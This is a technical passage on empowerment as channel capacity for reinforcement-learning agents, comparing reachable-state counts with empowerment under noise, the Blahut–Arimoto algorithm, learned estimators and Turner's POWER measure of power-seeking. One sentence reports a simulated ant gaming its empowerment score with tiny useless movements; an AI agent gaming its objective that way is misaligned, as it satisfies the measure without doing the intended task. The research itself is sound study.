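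Other noise leaves the agent's control intact but still makes the count too high. Suppose part of the grid is icy, so that each move carries the agent one or two cells in the chosen direction, with equal probability. Standing still works normally. After one action the agent could be in any of nine cells, so the count gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. But the outcomes of different actions never overlap, so the end cell always identifies the action, and empowerment is 2.32 bits, as on firm ground. Trîmbiţaş (2012), in *Channel Capacity*, gives a smaller example with two inputs and two possible outputs for each, and remarks that this channel "appears to be noisy, but really is not". Jung and colleagues note that, for a given number of actions, empowerment is highest when no two actions can lead to the same state.

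### How far off the count can be

In the table, the "count" is the logarithm of the number of possibly reachable end states, and the effective number of outcomes is two raised to the empowerment in bits.

| Situation | Possibly reachable | Surely reachable | M | Count (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Effective outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equally likely outcomes, whatever the agent does | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 1 |
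| Two actions, each with a 10% chance of the other's outcome | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| Five moves, each replaced 20% of the time by a random one of the five | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.32 | 1.37 | 2.6 |
| 26 places in a circle; the agent lands on its chosen place or the next, with equal probability | 26 | 0 | 13 | 4.70 | 3.70 | 13 |
| Stay, or jump to a random one of 100 cells | 100 | 1 | 1 | 6.64 | 0.96 | 1.9 |

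In all but the last case, the table of outcome probabilities is symmetric enough for a short formula. Let each row of the table hold the outcome probabilities for one action. If every row contains the same numbers in some order, and every column has the same total, then

capacity = log₂(number of outcomes) − H(row)

where H(row) is the entropy of any one row. Trîmbiţaş proves this in two steps. Every action leaves the same uncertainty about the outcome, so the conditional entropy is H(row) whatever the action probabilities. That leaves only the entropy of the outcome to maximise. Using all actions equally often makes the outcomes equally likely, because the columns have equal totals, so this entropy reaches its maximum.

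With eight equally likely outcomes, H(row) is three bits and cancels the whole count.

With two actions and a 10% slip, H(row) is 0.47 bits, which leaves a capacity of 0.53 bits. Scarlett (2023), in *Channel Coding*, shows that the capacity for two actions is generally one bit minus the entropy of the slip. At a slip probability of 50%, the outcome does not depend on the action, so the capacity is zero. At 100%, each action always produces the other's outcome, so the agent has full control again and the capacity is one bit. The number of reachable outcomes is two in all these cases.

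An agent has five moves, and 20% of the time a random move replaces the one it chose. The replacement is sometimes the same move, so the agent gets its chosen move with probability 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 and each of the other four with probability 0.04. The entropy of this distribution, H(row), is 0.95 bits, which reduces the agent's empowerment from 2.32 bits to 1.37, a loss of about 40%.

The circle of 26 places is adapted from the "noisy typewriter", a standard example in which each key prints its own letter or the next one in the alphabet. The agent can't be sure of reaching any particular place, but if it aims only for every other place, it has 13 options whose outcomes never overlap. Here M is 13 and empowerment equals log₂ M. If the agent instead hit its chosen place 90% of the time and the next one 10% of the time, M would still be 13, but empowerment would rise to 4.23 bits, or about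 19 effective outcomes.

Noise can also raise the count while it lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent can reliably step left or right, and then a hole opens in the floor. Whichever way the agent steps, it now falls in with probability ε. The number of outcomes rises from two to three, and its logarithm from 1 to 1.58 bits. This is another erasure channel, and Scarlett derives its capacity as 1 − ε bits. If ε is 10%, empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.9 bits.

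The choice between staying and jumping needs a separate calculation because the columns of its probability table have different totals. Staying always leaves the agent in its present cell, while a jump takes it to any of the 100 cells, including its present one, with probability 0.01 each. Roughan (2013), in *Information Theory*, uses a table of the same form, with one reliable and one unreliable input, as an example that the symmetric formula does not cover.

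The calculation is still short. If the agent ends up in some other cell, it must have jumped, and which of the 99 cells it is in gives no further information about its choice. The 99 cells can therefore count as a single outcome, "elsewhere". That leaves two actions and two outcomes, so empowerment is at most one bit. The only flaw in the agent's control is that a jump brings it back to its starting cell with probability p = 0.01. For a channel of this form,

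effective number of outcomes = 1 + (1 − p) × p^(p/(1 − p))

which is 1.945 here, or 0.96 bits. The maximising probabilities make the agent jump about 49% of the time.

The count is too high by 5.68 bits. About 2.42 of those bits arise because the present cell is much more likely than any of the other 99. The other 3.26 bits come from uncertainty about where a jump ends.

### A reversed ranking

Overestimating empowerment would do little harm if it left the order of states unchanged, as it may when the states have similar noise. Suppose an agent chooses among several outcomes, reaches the chosen one with probability 0.8, and otherwise lands on one of the others at random. Its empowerment still rises with the number of outcomes, from 0.28 bits for two to 0.66 for three, 0.96 for four and 1.20 for five.

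When one state is noisier than another, the count and empowerment can rank them differently. Suppose the agent can choose between two outcomes with certainty in the first state. In the second, it can aim for any of three outcomes, reaching the intended one with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The count ranks the second state higher, with 1.58 bits against 1, while empowerment ranks the first higher, with 1 bit against 0.66. The rankings agree again once the probability of reaching the intended outcome passes about 0.896. At 0.9, the second state's empowerment is 1.02 bits.

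However, a state with higher empowerment is not always more useful. Suppose each outcome carries a reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that the agent learns before it chooses. With two certain outcomes, the agent can expect the better of two rewards, which is 0.667 on average. With three outcomes, the best reward is 0.75 on average, and the other two average 0.375. If the agent hits its chosen outcome with probability 0.8, it can expect 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.675. The three uncertain outcomes therefore give a slightly higher expected reward, even though the state's empowerment is a third lower. Misses lower empowerment because they make the outcome a less reliable sign of the agent's choice, which is what mutual information measures, but they lower the reward only by the difference between the best outcome and the one the agent gets.

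In this example, the three outcomes bring more reward when the probability of a hit exceeds 7/9 (about 0.778). Empowerment and expected reward therefore rank the two states in opposite orders when that probability is between 0.778 and 0.896.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with a state that has three possible outcomes. Each action reaches its intended outcome with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. This state has an empowerment of about 0.57 bits, against 1 bit for a state with two certain outcomes. The researchers draw the rewards from normal distributions with a mean of zero and let the agent pick the option with the highest expected reward. The agent's average reward is about 0.95 with three outcomes and 0.80 with two, so it adapts better to unknown rewards in the state with less empowerment.

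The paper's comparison depends on how it scales the rewards. Each reward's variance equals the number of outcomes, which is three in one state and two in the other. If every reward had a variance of one, the average would be about 0.55 for the three outcomes and 0.56 for the two certain ones, making the certain ones slightly better. The paper's hit probability is just below 7/9, where the order changes. The example with a probability of 0.8 shows that the conflict is real, but it covers a narrower range than the paper's figure suggests.

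### The noisy taxi

The taxi world of Jung and colleagues is noisy because each move has a 20% chance of being random. The taxi has six actions (four moves, picking up a passenger and dropping one off), so there are 216 action sequences over three steps. Jung and colleagues plotted scores from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (2.24 to 3.97 bits), or about 5 to 16 effective end states. They accordingly describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states that the agent can bring about.

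While the taxi is only driving around, noise affects its empowerment but not the count. A random move takes the taxi to a cell it could also have chosen, so the cells it might reach are the same at any level of noise. On a five-by-five grid without inner walls, the count would be 21 from the centre and 10 from a corner.

Delivering a passenger, by contrast, makes the count much too high. The taxi then returns to the centre, and a new passenger appears with a random location and destination. If the location and destination always differ, there are 4 × 3 = 12 combinations. A taxi that delivers its passenger with its first action has two actions left and could finish in any of 13 cells around the centre. With 12 possible passengers, that makes 156 end states. The taxi has some control over which of the 13 cells it ends up in, but none over the passenger, so the 12 combinations add nothing to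 its empowerment.

The published map peaks at the passenger's destination. Jung and colleagues attribute the peak's height to the return to the centre, which gives the taxi a new way to affect its world. A map of counts would peak far higher there, mostly because of the random draw for the next passenger.

Another example from the same paper, with three states and two actions, shows how noise changes the effect of a longer horizon. From state 1, one action keeps the agent there with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it to state 2. The agent can end in any of the three states at every horizon from two to five steps, so the count stays at three. But the effective number of outcomes falls from 2.17 at two steps to 2.10 at three, 2.05 at four and 2.02 at five. Staying in state 1 becomes less reliable as the horizon grows. Repeating the action keeps the agent there for two steps with probability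 0.81, but for five steps with probability only 0.59.

State 2 in this example offers exactly two effective outcomes at every horizon. Choosing action sequences uniformly at random would again underestimate this, giving 1.14 at five steps, because many of the sequences lead into state 3, which the agent can never leave.

### What a count-seeking agent does near randomness

An agent that seeks the highest count of reachable states will move towards places where chance can produce many different results. Suppose it can enter either a room where it chooses among four exits or a room where the spin of a wheel with eight positions determines what happens next. The logarithm of the count is two bits for the exits and three for the wheel, so the agent goes to the wheel, where it has no control over the result.

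An agent that seeks high counts can be attracted to a random device without using it. Suppose an interior cell in an open room of 10 × 10 cells has a device that lets the agent jump to a random cell. With a horizon of one action, the agent can reach five cells from anywhere else in the interior, but from the device it could land in any of the 100. The logarithm of the count rises from 2.32 to 6.64 bits. The agent would walk to the device and stay there, since the score depends only on the jump being available. Empowerment also rises there, because jumping is a real extra option, but only to 2.52 bits, an increase equivalent to adding about three-quarters of one reliable outcome.

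The count also gives unlikely outcomes the same weight as likely ones. Suppose an agent can either buy a lottery ticket or not, and its sensor reports only whether it has won. Both readings are possible, so the logarithm of the count is one bit. If the ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the agent's empowerment is only about half a millionth of a bit.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) discusses a different lottery problem, which capacity does not solve. Some ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win if they cannot work out which ticket it is. In the paper's formal version, an agent has an astronomical number of actions. One leads to a certain end state, another to a second, and all the rest to a third. An agent that tries actions at random will almost certainly never find the first two. Because there is no noise, the agent can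 reach each of the three end states with certainty, so both the count and empowerment are log₂ 3. Neither score corrects for the agent's ignorance, as with the undiscovered sequences in the corridor.

Very weak noise can make a map of counts useless. If every action in the 10 × 10 room had a one-in-a-million chance of sending the agent to a random cell, the agent could possibly reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell would have the same count. Counting only the cells the agent is certain to reach would not help, because there would be none. But five-step empowerment would change by less than a thousandth of a bit.

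Sparse sampling, which its inventors used only in deterministic worlds, would have a related weakness in a noisy simulator. Running the same action sequence twice could add two end states to the total, even though the agent made no new choice.

### Checking a transition table

A table with one row for each action sequence and one column for each end state is enough to tell whether empowerment still equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Each entry is the probability that the row's sequence leads to the column's end state.

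1. Delete every column that contains only zeros.
2. If one column is a multiple of another, merge the two by adding them. The two end states are equally good evidence for each possible action sequence, so merging them does not change the mutual information.
3. If every remaining column contains a 1, empowerment is exactly the logarithm of the number of remaining columns.
4. If some column does not, empowerment is below that logarithm. Any set of rows that never have positive entries in the same column gives a lower limit, namely the logarithm of the number of rows in the set.

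Without merging, the test shows whether the plain count is exact. Merging also removes randomness unrelated to the agent's choices. On the icy grid it reduces nine columns to five, each of which contains a 1, so empowerment is exactly log₂ 5. The eight outcomes that don't depend on the agent's actions become a single column of ones, so empowerment is zero. The 100 cells of the random jump become two columns, "here" and "elsewhere". The "elsewhere" column contains no 1, because a jump may lead back to the same cell, so empowerment is below one bit. This one-bit limit is much closer to the true 0.96 bits than the original limit of 6.64.

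The table has to describe all n steps together. If every action has a certain outcome, so does every sequence, and the count is valid. But a sequence can have a certain outcome even when its individual actions don't. Suppose each step in a corridor carries the agent one or two cells at random, and the end wall stops it. An agent that starts two cells from the last cell and steps towards it twice is sure to finish there, although its position after the first step is uncertain.

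Surely reachable states are harder to find than possibly reachable ones. The set-based counting program finds the possible end states if it adds every state that an action can produce with probability above zero. To find the sure ones, a program has to track the set of states the agent might be in for each action sequence, and check whether only one state is left at the end. It can still merge sequences that lead to the same set.

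Finding the largest non-overlapping set of rows can also be slow in a big table, but any non-overlapping set gives a valid lower limit. If the lower and upper limits are close, they may be enough to tell which of two states has more empowerment. Otherwise, the capacity itself must be computed. An agent that can notice and correct errors as it acts may also have more control than a table of fixed sequences shows.

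## Computing empowerment when outcomes are uncertain

When neither the count nor the bounds settle a question, a program can compute the capacity itself from the table of outcome probabilities. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published the standard method in 1972.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Write p(s′ | a) for the probability that action sequence a ends in state s′, and q(a) for the weight, or probability, that the calculation gives to the sequence. Start with equal weights and repeat three steps:

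1. Average the outcome distributions of all sequences, using the current weights: r(s′) = Σ q(a) p(s′ | a).
2. Score each sequence by how far its own distribution lies from this average: D(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / r(s′)]. Outcomes with p(s′ | a) = 0 add nothing.
3. Multiply each weight by 2 to the power D(a), then divide all weights by their total so that they add up to one.

The score D(a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. A sequence scores high if the other sequences rarely produce its outcomes, so that observing them is evidence that this sequence was used. The weighted average of the scores, Σ q(a) D(a), is the mutual information under the current weights.

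*Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (2020) gives the Kuhn–Tucker condition, which tests whether the weights are the best ones. All sequences in use must have the same score, and no unused sequence may have a higher one. When this holds, the shared score is the capacity, and the third step changes nothing.

Before the weights reach that point, the scores already enclose the answer:

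Σ q(a) D(a) ≤ Eₙ(s) ≤ largest D(a)

The left side holds because empowerment is the maximum over all weights, including the current ones. For the right side, averaging the current scores with the best weights gives the capacity plus the divergence between the average distribution under the best weights and the one under the current weights. This divergence is never negative, so the average score, and therefore the largest score, is at least the capacity. A program can therefore stop when the two sides are close enough. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, use a related test, in which the new weights are within δ bits of the capacity if no weight has grown by more than a factor of 2ᵟ in an update.

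These limits can be close together after very few updates. For the agent that can stay put or jump to a random one of 100 cells, equal weights on the two actions give limits of 0.960 and 0.986 bits on empowerment. One update narrows them to 0.9598 and 0.9603 bits.

### A run by hand

Suppose action A always leads to state 1, action B always leads to state 2, and action C leads to either with equal probability. Each state can be reached with certainty, so empowerment must be one bit.

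A and B always have equal weights here, so the average distribution always gives each outcome a probability of one half. A's outcome is twice as likely under A as under the average, so A scores one bit, and B does too for the same reason. C's distribution equals the average, so C scores zero. Each update therefore doubles the weights of A and B relative to C's.

| Updates | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Lower limit (bits) | Upper limit (bits) |
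|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 16/17 | 1 |

After nine updates the lower limit is 1,024/1,025, less than a thousandth of a bit too low. C's weight approaches zero but never reaches it. Without noise, a single update gives the exact answer.

We could have deleted C at the start. If a sequence's outcome distribution is a weighted average of other sequences' distributions, the agent can replace it with a random choice among those sequences, using the same weights. Each end state stays as likely as before, and the uncertainty about the end state once the sequence is known cannot increase. We can likewise merge two sequences with identical rows.

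### Mistakes with logarithms and stopping rules

The logarithm in the second step and the power in the third must have the same base. Scores in bits require powers of two, and scores in nats require the exponential function, exp. Salge and colleagues say they use base-2 logarithms throughout, but their update contains exp, so a programmer who follows the text literally will mix the two bases.

The mixture makes each update about 44% too strong. In the corridor with nine two-step sequences and five end cells, a correct first update gives every end cell a probability of 0.20, but the mixed version gives each outermost cell 0.24 and the starting cell 0.15. Further updates still lead to the right weights in this example, but the one-update check no longer works, and the usual proof that the estimate never falls no longer applies.

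Stopping when the estimate barely changes between updates, as both Salge and colleagues and Jung and colleagues suggest, is also risky, because a small change can mean slow progress. Suppose we replace C with two actions that do the same as A and B but fail 1% of the time. Their best weights are zero, since A and B do the same job perfectly, but their scores are only 0.08 bits lower, so their weights shrink slowly. A program that stops when the estimate rises by less than 0.001 bits will stop after 14 updates, still 0.025 bits short, a gap that the largest score would have revealed.

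Starting from equal weights, the calculation needs fewer than log(m)/ε updates to get within ε of the capacity, where m is the number of sequences. With 3,125 sequences and a tolerance of 0.01 bits, that is at most 1,161 updates. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024) shows this general limit and then improves on it.

Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2022) prove in *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* that no algorithm can take an arbitrary channel and compute its best weights, or even approximate them to within a chosen tolerance. A small example suggests why. Suppose two actions both lead to state 1, and a third leads to state 2. If one of the first two has a tiny chance of failing, the best weights put all of the pair's weight on the other. If the failure moves to the other action, the weight moves too, however tiny the chance of failure.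 The capacity is one bit throughout. The lack of an algorithm for the weights matters to someone who wants to use them for exploration, but an empowerment score needs only the capacity, which a program can compute to any accuracy.

### Uniform weights hide options

A simpler method is to skip the updates and report the mutual information for equal weights. Jung and colleagues compare the two methods in their world with three states and two actions. The table gives the effective number of outcomes under each method at horizons from one to five steps.

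| Starting state and weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, uniform | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| State 1, optimal | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 2, uniform | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| State 2, optimal | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| State 3, uniform | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| State 3, optimal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

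From state 2, the agent can always choose whether to enter state 3, which is a trap, or avoid it. We would get the uniform values in that row if only one sequence avoided the trap at each horizon, which would be one of two sequences at one step but one of 32 at five.

The uniform weights rank the three states correctly at every horizon here, but they make the agent appear to lose control as the horizon lengthens, even though it loses none in state 2.

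Duplicate actions can cause the same error in a single step. In another example from the paper, 99 of 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. Weighting all 100 actions equally gives about 0.08 bits, but the agent's empowerment is one bit.

### When the agent can look before it acts

So far, each row of the table has been a fixed action sequence. Suppose instead that a coin lands and the agent sees which side is up, then may turn the coin over. The relevant sensor reading is the side facing up at the end.

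If the agent has to decide whether to turn the coin before seeing it, heads and tails are equally likely either way, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. If it can look first, it can get heads by turning the coin only when it shows tails, or get tails by turning it only when it shows heads, so its closed-loop empowerment is one bit.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find this value if each row stands for a rule instead of a sequence. There are four rules: always turn the coin, never turn it, make it heads, and make it tails. The first two have the same outcome distribution, so they merge into one row, and the table becomes the same as the one for actions A, B and C.

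This approach soon becomes impractical, because a rule must specify an action for every possible history of readings. With five actions, two possible readings after each one, and a horizon of five, there are 5³¹ rules, or about 5 × 10²¹, compared with 3,125 action sequences.

An alternative is directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback:

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

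For each step t from 1 to n, the sum adds the information that the actions so far provide about the new reading, beyond what the earlier readings provide. Ordinary mutual information between all actions and all readings would also include the influence of readings on actions. For example, an agent that always makes the coin heads turns it exactly when it lands on tails. Its action therefore carries one bit about how the coin landed, although the action did not cause the landing. Directed information excludes this bit and is zero for this agent, whose final reading never varies.

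Salge and colleagues report that Capdepuy proposed directed information as a simpler way to calculate closed-loop empowerment and gave an example in which feedback raised empowerment. They expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. The coin example shows that the difference can be total, but not how common such cases are.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a human's empowerment as the maximum directed information from the human's actions to the whole trajectory, where each action may depend on everything the human has seen so far. This score is never lower than the open-loop score for the end state. It can be higher because the human responds to feedback, but also because the score covers the whole trajectory and not only the end state. In the coin example, an observer who sees both how the coin landed and how it finished can tell whether the agent turned it, so the trajectory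 score is one bit even if the agent decides in advance.

If the agent sees the complete state at each step, the trajectory score also has a computational advantage, because it splits into one-step problems. Let Vₖ(s) be the score with k steps left, and let V₀ be zero. Then

Vₖ(s) = max over q(a) of [I(A; S′ | s) + Σ q(a) p(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)]

A program can solve each step with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm by adding the average future value of an action to its score D(a). The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the horizon. In a deterministic world, the recursion just counts trajectories. For the human who can enter one of four rooms or wait, it gives 1, 5, 9 and 13 trajectories for zero to three steps, matching the 13 in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example.

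### How far exact calculation goes

Open-loop empowerment for the end state has no such recursion, so each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, show how quickly this becomes a problem for an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent's state includes its position, its energy and its beliefs about whether each source has food. With five actions and a horizon of five, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm typically needed about 50 updates per state, and the researchers had to run it for roughly 94,000 states.

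The empowered agent stayed near one food source, while an agent that maximises the variety of its future paths travelled between both. The sources are eight moves apart, and the empowered agent's horizon was too short to reach from one to the other, because a horizon of ten was considered to need too much computation. The other agent looked about 100 steps ahead. The comparison therefore reflects the difference in horizons as well as the difference in objectives.

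The algorithm can handle larger problems when the channel has special structure. Pinto and Ribeiro studied a channel that randomly deletes bits from a message. The earliest such calculations handled messages of up to 17 bits, and later work reached 28. Pinto and Ribeiro reached 31 bits, or about 2.1 billion possible inputs, by running the algorithm in parallel on graphics processors. An agent with five actions has more possible action sequences than that at a horizon of 14. They also calculated many probabilities from smaller stored tables instead of storing the full table, but this method may not work in a general world.

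Precise values take little computation when the horizon is short and there are few outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed one-step empowerment for 50,000 randomly generated states, each with eight actions and five outcomes, continuing until the limits were within 10⁻⁸ nats of each other. The average was 0.585 bits. Counting reachable outcomes would have given all 50,000 states the same score of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, because every action could lead to every outcome.

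All these calculations assume that the table is correct. If a program estimates the table from experience, chance differences between actions can look like control. Suppose a lamp has a 50% chance of lighting, whichever of two buttons the agent presses. If the agent tries each button once, the results will differ half the time. When they do, the table will show one bit of empowerment instead of zero. Jung and colleagues had their agents learn a model of single steps and predicted further ahead by feeding each average prediction back into the model. They noted that this tends to underestimate uncertainty, but considered the error negligible at their short horizons.

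### Learned estimates

When there are too many sequences to list, a neural network can estimate empowerment from samples. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* introduced an influential method of this kind in 2015. It trains a decoder, a network that sees the starting state and the end state and guesses which actions the agent took. If d(a | s′, s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the actual sequence, then

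I(A; Sₙ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ d(A | Sₙ, s)

The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Errors in those probabilities only lower the right side, so the right side is called a variational lower bound. For the faulty lamps, where the wrong lamp lights one time in four, a decoder that assigns 75% probability to its guess gives the true 0.19 bits. Assigning 90% gives only 0.06 bits, and assigning 95% gives a negative number.

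Mohamed and Rezende alternated between improving the decoder and improving the action probabilities. They compared the learned scores with exact ones in rooms of at most 400 states. In the world with two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90. A correlation of 1.00 would give an R² of 1.00 for the best-fitting straight line, so the reported R² presumably measures agreement with the exact values themselves. The learned scores would then rank the cells correctly but be somewhat too large or too small. That is good enough for choosing where to go, but the rooms had no moving objects, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy under noise. The method's final output is a network's approximation of the optimised bound, so it can be too high as well as too low.

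More recent work estimates a different quantity. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, train a collection of skills, or reactive policies. A classifier tries to tell from later states which skill the agent is using, and its success gives an estimated lower bound on the empowerment of the state where the skill began. Another policy learns to move to states with high estimates. (Several of the researchers also wrote *The Geometry of Empowerment*.)

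As in that paper, the score allows feedback and reads the outcome at a random time, so it is not n-step empowerment. It also includes only skills the agent has learned. The timing differs slightly because here the reading never comes before the first step, so a hall with k doors would score log₂ k bits instead of γ log₂ k.

The researchers tested the method in Craftax-Classic, a survival and crafting game with 17 actions. Without any reward from the game, the agent completed seven or eight of 22 achievements per run after a billion training steps. The best earlier reward-free method completed about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent gathered materials, made tools and, early in training, built shelters. In simulated physical worlds, the agent learned to move to the centre of an arena, to a ball or to a set of blocks, depending on what the score measured. The 2015 method and another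 learned estimator, LatentGCE, did so inconsistently or barely moved.

These results are strong evidence that the estimates can guide behaviour in large worlds, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate, because nobody can compute exact values there for comparison. The choice of sensor also helped. In Craftax-Classic, the score covered only the agent's inventory, which made collecting and crafting valuable. When the researchers conditioned the classifier on the starting state, as the definition of empowerment requires, their simulated ant scored highly by making tiny, useless movements, so they used a less exact version for the physical worlds.

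### Count, bound or compute

Before calculating anything, decide whether the agent can respond to what it senses, and whether the outcome is the end state or the whole trajectory. Then use the cheapest method that answers the question:

1. **Count** if the world is deterministic and the starting state is known. Under noise, the count is still exact if every possible end state is also surely reachable. If the full set of states is too large, a sampled count gives a lower limit in a deterministic world.
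2. **Bound** if there is noise and the question is only which of two states has more empowerment. If one state's lower limit is above the other's upper limit, no further calculation is necessary.
3. **Compute** if the limits overlap. Merge identical rows, delete rows that are averages of others, and run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. To rank two states, stop when the weighted average score of one exceeds the largest score of the other. To report a value, give both limits.
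4. **Estimate** with a learned method if the table is too large. Test the method first on a smaller version of the world where exact values are available, and state which form of empowerment it estimates.

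## What the equivalence says about counting as a measure of power

The formula Eₙ(s) = log₂ |Rₙ(s)| gives the number of reachable states a precise meaning, provided the world is deterministic. In that case, empowerment contains the same information as the count, so it also leaves out whatever the count leaves out.

### A number of messages

After five moves on the open grid, the agent can be in any of 61 cells. It could therefore send any one of 61 prearranged messages, such as the 26 letters, the ten digits and 25 stock phrases, to a friend who knows the starting cell and sees the final one. The count of reachable states is the number of different messages the agent could send this way, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits.

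The count has this meaning only if the agent can bring about each counted state with certainty, as it can in any deterministic world.

The friend only needs to tell the messages apart, so every distinguishable end state counts equally, regardless of its value or how similar it is to the others. Suppose the cell immediately east of the agent is a deadly pit. The agent can reach 58 other cells in five moves, and lying dead in the pit is a 59th end state. Fencing off the pit removes that end state and lowers the agent's empowerment from 5.88 to 5.86 bits. A longer horizon does not help, since the pit remains a possible end state. A dead agent has zero empowerment, but that matters only when an agent is deciding whether to enter the pit, and it does not affect the score of the cell beside it. Equal weighting is also why trivial switches can outscore useful options.

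### Adding scores along a path

Taking the logarithm preserves the ranking of individual states, because a larger count has a larger logarithm, but it can change the ranking of paths when an agent adds up scores along them. Ji and colleagues, for example, define the policy that seeks potential empowerment as the one with the highest discounted sum of empowerment over the states it visits.

If one path passes through a state with a count of 1 and then one with a count of 16, and another passes through two states with counts of 5, the first path has the higher total count, 17 against 10. But its total empowerment is lower, at 0 + 4 = 4 bits against 2.32 + 2.32 = 4.64 bits.

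Adding counts treats the options in all the states as one list from which the agent picks once. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying the counts, as if the agent could pick separately in each state, which gives 16 combinations on the first path and 25 on the second. Neither total describes what the agent can do, because using an option in the first state may take the agent away from the second state. Both are ways of scoring a path, and a designer has to choose between them.

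Averages have the same problem. An equal chance of ending up with 1 or 16 options has a higher average count than 5 options for certain (8.5 against 5) but a lower average in bits (2 against 2.32). The choice between counts and bits matters less if the agent stays at its destination. After one more step in the same final state, the first path leads by both measures, with a total of 8 bits against 6.97.

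### What another option is worth

Power can also mean the ability to get what one might want. To compare this with a count, suppose that each of k end states carries an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the agent learns the rewards before it acts. The best reward is below x only if all k rewards are, which has probability xᵏ. The average best reward is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

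The average best reward is 0.5 with one option, 0.667 with two, and 0.833 with five. In the 10 × 10 maze, the best cell had 46 reachable states at a horizon of five, compared with 61 on open ground. Empowerment therefore differs by 0.41 bits, but the average best reward differs by only about half a per cent, at 0.979 in the maze and 0.984 in the open.

The count still ranks the states correctly. Whatever distribution the rewards come from, the best of 61 independent draws is on average at least as good as the best of 46. But the difference between two counts, or between their logarithms, may not match the difference in average best reward, and this again matters when scores are added up.

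| Counts along the path | Total count | Total bits | Total average best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 16 | 17 | 4.00 | 1.44 |
| 5, then 5 | 10 | 4.64 | 1.67 |
| 2, then 64 | 66 | 7.00 | 1.65 |
| 8, then 8 | 16 | 6.00 | 1.78 |

With uniform rewards, bits agree with the reward total for the first pair of paths but not for the second. The logarithm still overvalues large menus, because a reward cannot exceed 1.

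The logarithm of the number of reachable states is a better measure of power when rewards have no upper limit and very high rewards are exponentially rare. If rewards are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the best of k rewards averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows at almost the same rate as log k. The best reward averages 4.42 with 46 options and 4.70 with 61. No single way of scaling the count suits every kind of reward.

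### POWER as average achievable reward

Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines a measure called POWER along these lines. It draws a reward for every state from a chosen distribution, lets the agent follow the best policy for those rewards, and averages the result over many draws:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × (average reward at step t under the best policy)

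The sum runs from t = 1 to infinity, so it excludes the reward of the present state. The discount factor γ is between zero and one, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step.

If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is lowest, at 0.5, when the agent has no choice about its future. It is highest when the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. In that case POWER equals k/(k + 1), where k is the number of states, so it depends only on how many states the agent can reach.

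In other cases, the count gives a lower limit. If an agent can surely reach k states in n steps and can then stay where it is, one possible plan is to go to the best of them and remain there. Rewards on the way are never negative, so

POWER(s) ≥ γⁿ⁻¹ × k/(k + 1)

With γ = 0.95 and a horizon of five, the guaranteed minimum is 0.801 for 61 cells and 0.797 for 46, so the large difference between the counts hardly affects it.

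The thesis makes two objections to empowerment as a measure of control. The first is that the horizon is arbitrary, and empowerment may never converge as the horizon grows. For example, if an agent starts in a hub with four rooms around it and must move at every step, it can be in any of the four rooms after an odd number of moves, so its empowerment is two bits. After an even number, it is always back in the hub, so its empowerment is zero. POWER, by contrast, approaches a limit as γ approaches one.

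The second objection is that counting reachable states ignores the choices an agent makes on the way to them. Suppose an agent enters one of two middle rooms and then one of two back rooms. In the first building, the left middle room leads only to the left back room, and the right middle room only to the right back room. In the second building, each middle room leads to both back rooms. The agent has one bit of empowerment in both buildings, whether the horizon is one step or two, yet it has more control in the second. If the left middle room and the right back room each contain a prize, the agent can collect both in the second building but only one in the first. If all four rooms contain independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent can collect 1.33 on average in the second building and 1.23 in the first.

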